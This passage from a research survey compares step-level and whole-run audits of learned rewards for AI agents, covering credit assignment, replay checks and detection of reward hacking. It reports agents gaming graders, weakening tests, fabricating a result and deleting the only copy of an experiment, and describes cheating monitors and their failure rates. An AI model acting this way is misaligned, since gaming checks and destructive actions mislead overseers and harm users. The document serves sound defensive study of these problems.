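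The researchers tested what the reward depended on by rewording the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent.

The same kind of edit had looked reassuring before training, when rewording ordinary solutions usually changed a larger Skywork model's scores by less than 0.1. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in size, but as with Tien and colleagues' robots, the flaw was easier to see once a policy had optimised the reward.

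### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have planted a flaw in a learned reward and compared how well step-level and whole-run inspection detect it with the same number of runs or human judgements.

The nearest comparison is *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), which describes how an examiner who knows the correct reward can check, with few questions, whether an agent's own reward leads to the right behaviour. Brown, Schneider and colleagues tested agents with wrong rewards in random gridworlds in two main ways. In one test, agents chose which of two runs they preferred, and in the other, they indicated what they would do in selected states.

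The questions about runs detected every misaligned agent. The questions about single actions were usually accurate but missed some misaligned agents, because an agent that is indifferent between a right and a wrong action may happen to give the right answer. A strict preference between two runs, by contrast, directly constrains the agent's reward.

Brown and colleagues prove that reading the agent's reward at single states also works perfectly, and takes at most one reading per feature, if the examiner and the agent describe states with the same list of features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The result therefore doesn't show that whole runs are better in general. In the weaker test, the examiner asked about actions, not rewards. The examiner could also construct the most revealing runs, and the tests used different numbers of questions.

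Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a reward by adding 0.5 to a language model grader's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could see when the model being trained began to exploit the bonus.

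Exploitation began in six of eight settings, between training steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good responses. A model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a test of health advice, compared with 47.4 for one trained without the bonus.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. But each response in those logs has a single score, so the experiment can't show whether scores for separate steps would have revealed the flaw sooner.

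## What do long agent tasks show about judging steps instead of outcomes?

Most inspections of learned rewards have used games, gridworlds or short mathematical solutions. Studies of long agent runs usually examine at which step the agent went wrong and whether a model can find that step. Their results show what outcome scores miss and how hard it is to judge steps. But these studies concern agents' mistakes, so they bear on misspecified rewards only where someone compares the credit a reward gives each step with a separate judgement of that step. Only a few studies from 2026 come close to doing this.

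### What outcome scores missed

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 from computer-use tasks in a terminal, 565 from software repositories and 102 from biological data analysis. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents probably fail less often.

A step has to meet three conditions to count as a mistake. The agent must commit to a decision that changes the state of the task, not just read a file. The decision must be wrong on the evidence available at that point. It must also lead away from any path that could still solve the task. A later step can still offset the damage, and the researchers count a run as recovered if it solves the task in the end.

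Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. A third annotator settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded the few runs that stayed unresolved. The interface for the science runs showed annotators a language model's suggestions, which may have led them towards the same answer.

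Step labels and outcomes often did not match. In 343 runs the agent made a mistake and still solved the task. In another 588 it failed without any single step where it clearly went wrong. Together these were 37 percent of all runs. Half of the failed software runs had no identifiable first mistake.

How much a mistake affected the outcome also depended on the environment. Software agents still solved the task in 72 percent of the runs where they made a mistake, because failing tests and error messages exposed it, compared with 19 percent for computer-use agents. A step that reviewers call wrong can therefore have a small effect on the outcome in one setting and a large one in another, even if the reward is sound.

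Mistakes came in clusters. In software, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. If a reward penalises mistakes, its step scores will therefore tend to be correlated within a run. In the dilution calculation, such correlation made a flaw at one step even harder to see in the total.

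In some runs that the benchmarks scored as solved, the agent did serious harm. In one, it ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another, it fabricated a result instead of computing it. In a separate safety audit, language models judged the agent's actions and flagged 65 as unsafe across all the runs. Every one was unnecessary for the task, and 75 percent were irreversible. The two judges disagreed about how common such harm was. Between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, or at most about 1 percent of solved runs.

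An outcome score can't show any of the 65 unsafe actions, and 54 percent of them were in steps labelled correct. The labels record whether a step hurts the task, and deleting someone's experiment to free disk space may help the agent finish. If a learned reward gave credit for such a deletion, an auditor who compared the reward with these labels would often see nothing wrong.

### Can models find the first mistake?

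The researchers put 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and tested six general-purpose models as judges. Each judge had to name the step with the first mistake or report that there was none. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of flawed runs in which the judge named the exact step. The second is its F1 score for detecting whether a run contained a mistake. The last row shows what a judge would score by flagging every run as flawed.

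| Judge | Software | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8; 65.1 | 29.9; 88.1 | 57.9; 73.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1; 63.7 | 32.2; 87.8 | 50.0; 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2; 42.8 | 24.6; 88.2 | 39.5; 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9; 69.9 | 32.3; 87.2 | 63.2; 80.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9; 64.9 | 27.7; 85.2 | 36.8; 65.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1; 65.0 | 22.7; 82.4 | 52.6; 70.1 |
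| Flagging every run | –; 67.5 | –; 85.7 | –; 54.3 |

The best judge located the first mistake in 26.8 percent of the flawed software runs and 32.3 percent of the flawed computer-use runs. Results were better on the science runs, probably because those runs were much shorter.

Judges often came close to the right step. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of it in 48.7 percent of the flawed software runs, more than twice as often as it named the exact step. But even a small error can matter in an audit. In the invented coding run, a judge that was one step late would blame step 5, which the reviewer accepts, instead of the weakened test.

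The researchers conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. The F1 scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because so many runs contained mistakes that flagging every run would score 67.5 in software. Only GPT-5.5 did better than that. In computer use, the best judge beat this strategy by less than three points. Science was the only area where every judge clearly beat it.

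The judges also had strong biases. GPT-5.5 caught 97.8 percent of the flawed computer-use runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 144 of the 180 clean ones. In software, Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than two-thirds of the flawed runs. A reward based on such a judge would be wrong in the same way, but comparing the judge's verdicts on whole runs with human labels would be enough to reveal the bias.

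### A small verifier trained on step labels

The same researchers trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. Gemini 3 Flash wrote explanations for the human labels, and Scout learned to imitate those explanations on 1,904 software and computer-use runs. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward Scout for matching the labels.

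Designing that reward took some care. Suppose $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout recognises and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it catches. Their average would be 0.5 for a verifier that called every step correct and caught no mistakes. Since most steps are correct, such a verifier would be hard to beat. The researchers used the product instead, which is zero in that case. For a failed run, the full reward was

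$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,g,$$

where $g$ is 1 if Scout's verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. The second term gives the model something to learn from before it can find any mistakes. For a correct run, the score of 1 for $R_cR_i$ required Scout to accept every step.

On 258 runs kept out of training, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger general-purpose judges, according to a chart in the paper. It also did so on the science runs, although it had not trained on any. This suggests that a small model can learn to locate mistakes if it is trained on good labels.

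Scout could also pick the best of several attempts at a task. Success rose from 81.8 percent for a single attempt to 90.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1 to 53.2 percent on the science benchmark BixBench. With Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing instead, success was 84.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 75.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of these differences are small. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the 75.6 percent is Claude Opus 4.6's score, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.8 percent in a single attempt.

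The selection test also compares whole runs. Scout gave each attempt a single probability of being correct, and the test selected the attempt with the highest probability. Training on step labels may well have improved these estimates. Checking this would require comparing Scout with a model of the same size trained only on outcomes, but the researchers compared it with larger, general-purpose models.

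### The same models judging runs and steps

*CUARewardBench* (2025) allows a more direct comparison, because it tests the same models on judging both outcomes and steps. Annotators judged the success of 272 runs on desktop software and the correctness of 346 individual steps. The runs came from seven agents, and each run had fewer than 25 steps.

The benchmark defines a correct step as one that raises the probability of success. Its label is the sign of a prefix difference, with true success in place of a learned score. TRAVERSE judges a decision on the evidence available at the time, so it could label a reasonable gamble that failed as correct even if the benchmark labels it incorrect.

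The table shows overall accuracy when the models used the same prompt for both tasks. Calling every run a success would be right 51.1 percent of the time, and calling every step correct would be right 52.6 percent of the time.

| Model | Runs | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 80.1% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5VL-32B | 75.4% | 64.0% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | 73.2% | 59.5% |
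| GUI-OWL-7B | 69.9% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| SE-WSM-7B | 54.8% | 54.9% |

Every model except the weakest was better at judging runs than steps. With the best prompt for each task, GLM-4.5V-106B scored 82.0 percent on runs and 67.9 percent on steps.

The choice of steps accounts for some of the gap. Annotators looked for good actions that were not obvious and bad actions that seemed reasonable, and they mostly left out redundant actions because these were hard to identify reliably. An average step would probably be easier to judge. The models are also older and open-weight, and newer models may do better on both tasks.

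The models judged steps differently when they could see how the run continued. When the prompt showed the run only up to the step being judged, GLM-4.5V-106B recognised 44.5 percent of the bad steps and 89.0 percent of the good ones. When the prompt showed the whole run, it recognised 67.7 percent of the bad steps but only 66.1 percent of the good ones. The prompts also differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that hindsight makes a judge stricter without making it much more accurate.

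Combining judges made their verdicts more reliable but left many steps unjudged. When three combinations of model and prompt had to agree, 81.7 percent of the steps they called correct were correct, and 85.1 percent of those they called incorrect were incorrect. These figures imply that they agreed on only about 45 percent of the steps, compared with 65 percent of the runs. An auditor could use such a panel to find some clear mistakes but not to check a complete run.

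*AgentProcessBench* (2026), which has human labels for the steps of tool-using agents, reports that a model's ability to judge outcomes correlates strongly with its ability to judge steps. Step judgements also added useful information for choosing among several attempts. However, models were biased towards calling steps good. Weaker agents could also have a higher proportion of correct steps because they stopped early, before their errors multiplied. A reward based on the average step score would favour those agents.

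### Good steps in failed runs

An outcome score gives every step of a failed run the same bad mark. In *VimRAG*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether some of those steps had been useful. Their agents answered questions by searching a collection of text, images and videos. They divided the steps of each run into those that found important evidence and those that were irrelevant or repeated an earlier search. They then removed one group and had a model answer the question from what remained.

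Failed runs that contained valid evidence recovered when the redundant steps were removed. The agents had found the evidence they needed but reasoned over too much irrelevant material. In successful runs, removing the evidence did not reduce performance to zero, which suggests that the model could sometimes answer without it. A successful outcome therefore doesn't prove that the search steps contributed to it.

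This was a deletion test that measured whether the answer was correct instead of using a learned score. The researchers gave the agent's collected observations to a separate model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, instead of rerunning the agent, so the change of model may explain part of the recovery. The test also removed whole groups of steps, so it can't show which redundant step led to the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues used the result to change how they trained agents. In a successful run, they excluded steps that were not on the path to the answer, so that training would not reinforce dead ends. In a failed run, they excluded searches that had found relevant evidence, so that training would not discourage them. This method needs reference annotations identifying the relevant evidence, and coding tasks rarely come with similar annotations.

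### When the evidence is outside the transcript

All these judgements depend on the transcript containing enough information to judge a step. In one *CUARewardBench* case, an agent had to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, but the screenshots never showed the file size, so the reward model could not determine that the agent had succeeded. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests verifiers that also lack access to the environment, using 148 recorded runs with 841 annotated errors.

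For *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) collected 456 agent runs from three public benchmarks. Annotators found reward hacking, where an agent raises its measured score without doing the intended task, in 314 of them (69 percent). This is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the researchers selected the runs from more than 31,000 and included some exploits that people had deliberately elicited.

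The timing of the exploits supports checking the steps within a run, since inspecting only the initial setup or the final answer would miss them. The median first attempt came 60 percent of the way through, and the median first success at 76 percent. The agents had usually done legitimate work before that.

A language model did badly at recognising reward hacking from transcripts. It received the task, the agent's transcript and the official result, but no record of what the evaluation system had done internally. Its average accuracy over three trials was 36.4 percent. By majority vote across the trials, it missed 65 percent of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the others. These error rates suggest that the sample was 40 runs of each kind.

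Zheng and colleagues conclude that a transcript alone doesn't contain enough signal. That may be true, but uninformative transcripts should still lead to about 50 percent accuracy in a balanced sample, and the judge's accuracy was only 36.4 percent. The judge may have been responding to something systematically misleading, or using a different standard from the annotators.

The annotators used the transcript to see what the agent had attempted, the grader's source code to see whether that attempt could affect the result, the outcome record to see whether it did, and the environment's configuration to see whether the opportunity existed. In the invented coding run, for example, the transcript shows that the agent weakened a test, but not whether the official grader would use that test or its own copy.

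BenchShield, which used records from the evaluation system, classified runs much more accurately than the transcript judge. It sorted runs into three groups: safe runs, honest runs on tasks with a loophole, and runs that exploited a loophole. It returned a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 96 percent of those verdicts were right. Of the 60 runs with an exploit, it identified 50, returned no verdict on 8, and classified 2 as honest runs on tasks with a loophole. The comparison with the transcript judge's 36.4 percent is rough because that judge had a different sample and only two possible answers.

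Some exploits did leave enough evidence in the agent's own work to be identified. In two cases that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, the submitted file's content and edit history were enough to establish the exploit. Monitoring which protected files the agent had touched would have revealed nothing.

If a learned reward takes only the transcript as input, an auditor can measure which steps affected its score without any other record of the run. But judging whether it should have rewarded those steps may require evidence missing from the transcript, such as the grader's code, the state of the files or a record of what the agent's commands actually did.

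### Comparing credit with an independent standard

Three studies from 2026 check the credit for individual steps against something other than training results, though none of them uses human step labels.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, had an agent diagnose its own runs in ALFWorld, the household tasks that HCAPO also used. For each error, the agent names the type and the step and quotes the relevant text, and a program checks the quotation. A regression then estimates how strongly each type of error is associated with failure and turns this into a price. The penalty for step $t$ is

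$$\delta_t=P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r},$$

where $P$ is the total penalty for the run and $h_t$ is the sum of the prices of the errors at that step. If a wrong fix had a price of 0.5 and a weakened test a price of 1, and the coding run had no other priced errors, step 4 would get two-thirds of the penalty.

Judging steps helps when all the attempts at a task have the same outcome, because comparing outcomes then teaches the agent nothing. This happened in 59 to 64 percent of cases in early experiments. FAULT could find differences between attempts in 95 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for GiGPO, the method that AdaStep modifies.

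To check which steps received the credit, the researchers used a separate language model to mark the decisive error in failed runs, without showing it the credit. They ranked the steps of each run by penalty and averaged the reciprocal of the decisive step's rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random order 0.266.

FAULT's credit clearly agreed better with the judge. But the diagnoses also came from a language model, which was trained on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model and the judge may share blind spots. The poor results on TRAVERSE are another reason not to assume that a language model picks the right step.

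FAULT could be useful in an audit because it sets the penalty for a type of error to zero if runs with more of those errors do not have worse outcomes. In training, this removes an unhelpful penalty. If the outcome were a learned score, a zero penalty would be a warning that the error might not lower the reward, or might even raise it. For example, a weakened test that led to scores of 0.90 would get a penalty of zero.

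Haiyue Zhang's *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) used reruns as the standard. At 172 points in 43 ALFWorld runs, Zhang restored the situation and compared the agent's original action with four alternatives. Zhang did 16 reruns for each action and repeated the whole procedure once with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520.

Even these measurements were only partly repeatable. The contributions from the two sets had a correlation of 0.736, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.330, probably because a few large effects produced the higher figure and most effects were too small to rank reliably. Intervals around the individual estimates excluded zero at only 3 of the 172 points. The rankings agreed better within single runs, with a median correlation of 0.600 where Zhang could calculate one.

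In an earlier set of measurements, with three reruns per action, a language-model judge's scores had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with the measured contributions. Credit adapted from HCAPO had a median rank correlation of 0.019, indistinguishable from zero. Noise in the measurements would lower both correlations, so they don't prove that either kind of credit was worthless.

Zhang then tried to rescue 30 failed runs by changing one action. At the steps with the lowest HCAPO-style credit, the best alternative raised success by 8.54 percentage points over repeating the original action. Choosing steps at random and then picking the best alternative did only 3.33 points worse, with an interval from −2.08 to 13.33. Most of the gain may therefore have come from finding a better action rather than from using credit to choose the step.

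*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) gives the clearest example of step credit exposing a bad training signal. It uses a model that returns a probability for each step, with no written explanation, and adds credit based on these probabilities to the usual reward. Before training, the researchers checked which actions the credit would encourage in WebShop, the simulated online shop.

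In the shopping task, an agent can succeed only by opening a product, selecting its options and buying it. Untrained agents often select the wrong options or buy the wrong product, so those steps got low scores, while searching and going back scored far above the average. Training on this credit would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. The individual scores may have been reasonable, since the agent was choosing badly. The problem came from comparing difficult but necessary steps with easy ones. It could be seen by looking at the credit for each kind of action, without labels for individual steps.

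## How should a step-level audit be run and checked?

Because a search through a long run will turn up some false suspicions, an audit needs a fixed order of work, ending in a claim that new runs could refute:

1. Choose the runs, including some from a policy trained to maximise the learned reward.
2. Remove potential shaping, if the reward scores individual steps.
3. Attribute the score with a method that needs little computation.
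4. Rerun the agent from the few steps that stand out.
5. Compare the results with human judgements of the same steps.
6. State the suspected flaw as a prediction and test it on new runs.

### Choosing the runs

Tien and colleagues' robot arm began to spin only after a policy had optimised the learned reward, so an auditor who looks only at ordinary runs may never see such behaviour. The auditor still needs ordinary runs to see how often the same pattern appears in legitimate work.

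Some reward flaws can be found before training starts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined short programming problems whose tests sometimes accept wrong code. It used 16 solutions per problem from an untrained model to estimate how easily wrong code could pass each problem's tests. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with where training later rewarded wrong solutions. The reward came from tests rather than a learned model, but an auditor could sample runs in the same way to check a learned reward.

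If the reward model gives a whole transcript only one score, the auditor can skip the preprocessing that removes shaping and start with attribution.

### A budget for one run

Suppose a run has 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each. The auditor plans to rerun five steps, with eight continuations for each of two actions.

| Method | Calls | Tokens the reward model reads | New agent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
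| Prefix differences | About 100 scores | 10 million | 0 |
| Single deletions | 100 scores, plus the full transcript | 20 million | 0 |
| Reruns of five steps | 80 partial runs, each scored once | 16 million | 4,000 |

The last row assumes that the five steps lie halfway through the run on average and that reruns end at about the original length. The 80 partial runs then take as much agent work as 40 complete ones.

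Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's contribution. With the standard deviation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the standard error of that estimate is 0.15. The true contribution must be about 0.4 to have an 80 percent chance of being detected, or about 0.5 after allowing for five comparisons. The audit would probably detect the weakened test in the coding run, which contributed 0.70, but would probably miss a contribution of 0.2.

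An auditor might choose two steps with high attributions, two that reviewers consider wrong and one at random. Over many runs, the random picks show how much the screening misses. Choosing all five steps by attribution would be a mistake. Deletion gave the weakened test a much lower attribution than the passing output or the summary, so an auditor relying on attribution alone would have been less likely to check it, even though it contributed a lot.

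The auditor should also rerun the original action instead of reusing the recorded score, because an agent that failed the first time may succeed on a rerun. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked models to repair failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office by replacing one action. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action. When the original action was replayed at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time, even though all the recorded runs had failed.

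In one case, a model replaced a refund and the agent failed all five times, but with the original refund it succeeded in three of five reruns. The replacement may well have done harm, though it would seem merely useless if compared only with the recorded failure.

### Comparing with human labels

Reviewers should judge the steps before they see any scores. They also need the files and the grader's code, because when Zheng and colleagues gave a judge only transcripts, it missed most of the reward hacking.

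High agreement with labels can be misleading if the labels tend to fall in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. In most of their failed runs the agent had given up, and by convention the label went to the point where it gave up. Only 66 of 596 failures had a step that replay could confirm as decisive.

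An attribution method that favours the final summary could look accurate for the same reason. Naagarajan and Streif therefore subtract from the method's accuracy that of the best rule that uses only position, such as always naming the first, middle or last step. They choose that rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half. Canale and Soulis's results suggest that this shortcut fails when attributions are checked with reruns instead of labels. One model's repairs raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it could choose any step, but by 28.1 when it had to choose the last.

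### Turning a suspicion into a prediction

*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates statements about whether a feature raises or lowers a reward model's score. Researchers can test such a statement by changing the feature, whereas a claim like "the reward likes confidence" is too vague to test.

For the coding run, an auditor might predict that on 40 new bugs the agent can't fix, runs that continue from a weakened test will score at least 0.3 higher on average than runs that continue from an honest edit. The auditor should set this threshold in advance and take the bugs from repositories that weren't used to form the suspicion.

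Testing a prediction about training requires two groups of policies that differ only in their reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two such groups, with five random seeds each, using the original tests for one and stricter tests for the other. The original, weaker tests gave 8.37 percentage points of extra reward, with no measured change in ability on held-out problems.

### The CA-ID Card

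A contribution of 0.70 means little without the conditions that produced it. Zhang's 2026 survey of credit assignment proposes a form for recording them, the CA-ID Card, with six fields. An auditor might fill it in for step 4 of the coding run as follows:

| Field | Entry for the weakened test | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and estimand | One step. The reference action adds a second leap year to the test and still requires 29 February. The target is the difference in average learned score. | Try another sensible reference, such as leaving the test alone. |
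| Effective state | The files after step 3, restored from a checkpoint, and the transcript so far. The agent's model rereads the text, so its internal state may differ slightly. | Confirm that the restored files match the originals. |
| Intervention provenance | Actual reruns in the restored environment. | Compare any substitute, such as deletion, with the reruns on the same steps. |
| Downstream protocol | The same agent and settings, at most 20 more steps, independent random seeds and an unchanged reward model. | Repeat with a stronger agent, which might fix the bug after an honest edit. |
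| Support and uncertainty | The agent sometimes makes each edit unprompted. Eight reruns of each give 0.70, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.99. | Drop the claim if the sign is wrong or the estimate misses the threshold set in advance. |
| Optimization interface | None, because nobody trains on this credit. | If a developer later does, compare training with and without it. |

Zhang notes that independent authors and reviewers have not yet tested the card, and that completing it doesn't guarantee a valid causal claim. It probably helps most by keeping auditors from presenting a deletion value as if it came from a rerun.

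### Planting a known flaw

An attribution method can produce plausible results and still be wrong, so the auditor should try it on a case where the answer is known. For example, the auditor can train a copy of the reward model to favour weakened tests, then check whether the method finds that flaw.

A test with a planted cue is too easy if the auditor knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on planted cues, such as a blurred background. The three types of explanation they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance. Feature attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compared explanations of models with and without a planted cue, and reached a more optimistic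 conclusion about some methods. A test of an audit method should therefore also include copies without the planted cue, and the auditor shouldn't be told which copies have it.

Giving an auditor more access to a model doesn't always improve its conclusions. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for planted biases in models that gave medical advice, and a judge rated its conclusions from 1 to 5. For one model with an age bias, the auditor scored 3.00 to 3.33 when it saw only the model's answers, but 1.00 every time it could also steer the model's internal activity. In one audit, it used its whole budget on a false theory about bipolar disorder and lithium. For a race bias, a readout of the model's internals raised the score from 3.44 to 4.44.

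Repeating an audit helps only if the auditor counts the results properly. *Distill to Detect* (2026) warns that auditors will raise more false alarms if they flag a model whenever any one of many audits reports a bias. It instead uses the share of audits that find the same bias, which was 28 of 30 in one test.

### Randomising the reward model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a check that needs no planted flaw. The researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and compared the explanations before and after. An explanation that hardly changes can't depend on what the network learned. If an attribution still highlights the coding run's summary when the weights are random, it may be responding to the summary's position or length. For return decomposition, the auditor also has to retrain the forecasting network on the randomised model's scores, because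 otherwise the forecasts won't change.

The result of a randomisation check can depend on how similarity is measured. In an image-classification test, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that one explanation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its randomised version, which would suggest failure, but that their top 10 percent of image patches had an overlap of only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. For a 100-step run, an auditor could compare the ten highest-ranked steps, of which two unrelated lists would share one on average.

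Passing the check is weak evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its result can depend on the task.

### Measuring the noise between identical reruns

Even reruns that should be identical can differ. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) estimated the credit for individual tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems, at points where the model was nearly undecided. Repeating the same requests with the same random seeds changed the sign of the estimate for 9 to 23 percent of the eligible tokens, mostly because the estimate moved to or from zero. Feeding the text back into the model, instead of resuming its saved internal state, raised that share by another 14 to 28 percentage points.

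The errors roughly cancelled in averages over many tokens, but they changed which tokens looked important. This is a problem for an audit that uses estimates to pick out a few steps. The differences disappeared completely with software that does the same arithmetic regardless of what other requests it is handling. Without such software, an auditor should run the original action twice, with eight continuations each time, and report the difference between the two results. For five steps, the repeat adds 40 partial runs.

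The environment can also make a replay differ from the original run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were in printed text. When that text was left out of the comparison, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

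Two reconstructions of a run can match on all these measures and still differ. Liu and Lu reconstructed one run in two ways that both passed every check, then ran the same extra program in each. The program logged out and tried to use an earlier login token. The token still worked in one reconstruction, where the program added a playlist, but not in the other. An auditor should therefore check whatever the later steps will use, as well as whether the output looks the same.

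If a language model chooses the steps, it also needs to be run more than once. When Canale and Soulis ran one model twice on the same failures, it chose the same step only 74 percent of the time.

### Checking whether two methods agree

Before comparing two methods, the auditor should write down whether they are expected to agree. At the last step of the coding run, editing the summary is the same operation as rerunning the agent with the edited summary, so any difference beyond noise indicates a bug. At step 4, the two methods measure different things, so values of 0.05 and 0.70 can both be right.

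*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a simulated three-step run where disagreement is correct. The outcome is bad only if the first two steps both go wrong. The Shapley estimates for the three steps were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and their total of 0.909 was close to the exact 0.91. The exact total implies that each of the first two steps goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the agent chooses again. Redoing step 1 and everything after it therefore lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 0.91, and redoing only from step 2 lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61 because both count the responsibility that the first two steps share.

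The example also shows how an early step can look important only because rerunning from it gives the agent another chance at a later decision. Shah looks for the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero, since that is the last point where choosing again could save the run. Comparing two fixed actions from the same state at step 4 of the coding run avoids much of this problem, because both sets of reruns get the same later chances.

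### Finding when exploitation began in training

An auditor with saved training checkpoints can also ask when a policy started to exploit the reward. Wang and colleagues tested an auditing agent on this question in a study of rubric-based reward hacking, in which they planted known bonuses in a grader's score. The agent saw prompts, responses, scores and grading criteria from training, but not the bonuses.

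The agent compares early and late checkpoints, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, and measures how common it is at several checkpoints in between. It then narrows the interval in which the shortcut starts to spread. The reference date was the point where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses that used the shortcut had both passed their thresholds. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the date that came up most often.

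Across six training runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference date by an average of 20 training steps and cost about five cents per run. One gradual case accounted for 82 of the 120 steps of total error. A simpler monitor that read samples from 16 evenly spaced checkpoints found nothing in three of the six runs. In a separate development trial, an agent that looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints dated the start to training step 631 instead of 116.

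These dates refer to checkpoints in training, not to steps within an agent's run. An auditor could use the method to decide to compare coding runs from before and after training step 116, but not to determine whether the weakened test or the summary earned the reward. All six training runs also contained exploitation, so the evaluation gives no false-alarm rate. The two settings where exploitation never began would have been natural controls.

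### A head-to-head test

Researchers could test whether step-level audits work better than whole-run comparisons by planting flaws in learned rewards and giving two teams, one using each method, equal resources to find them. They might fine-tune 160 copies of one reward model, 80 on preference labels altered to plant a flaw and 80 on unaltered labels. Both teams would audit every copy without knowing which were flawed. With 80 flawed copies, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60 percent from one of 80 percent.

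The flaws should include some that favour each team. A bonus for weakening one test is probably easier to find by looking at individual steps, while a small bonus for every extra step is probably easier to see in the totals. Other copies could reward two events only when they occur together, or fail to penalise a missing step. The researchers should also train policies on some of the flawed copies, because a wrong reward doesn't always lead to bad behaviour.

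The runs have to contain the behaviour that the audit looks for. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) adds this behaviour to real agent runs by inserting cheating commands and then updating only the later outputs that those commands would have changed. Its benchmark has 128 runs made this way and 41 with natural cheating. Cheating commands make up a median of 0.6 percent of a run, so they are hard to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead uses environments that record whether an agent used a planted exploit.

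The step-level and whole-run teams should get the same starting runs, reviewer hours and computing budget, along with runs from policies optimised against each reward. If the step-level team spends its budget on 80 partial reruns, the whole-run team could use the same budget to generate about 40 complete runs. Only 19 of the 42 papers that Zhang audited fully matched the model, data and budget in their comparisons.

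Each team would give a probability that the reward is flawed and name the behaviour it wrongly favours. The researchers should score the two answers separately, because a team might correctly reject a reward for the wrong reason. They should also report how many flaws each team finds at a fixed false-alarm rate, since teams with similar overall scores can differ widely on this measure.

In an example from *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a monitor looked for cheating in agent runs, with 2,352 legitimate runs for comparison. Removing the agents' commentary lowered the monitor's AUC only from 0.97 to 0.92, but at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the share of cheating runs it caught fell from 82 to 44 percent. In the proposed experiment, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would mean four false alarms among the 80 clean copies. The 95 percent interval would be about 2 to 12 percent, so estimating the rate precisely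 would require more clean copies.
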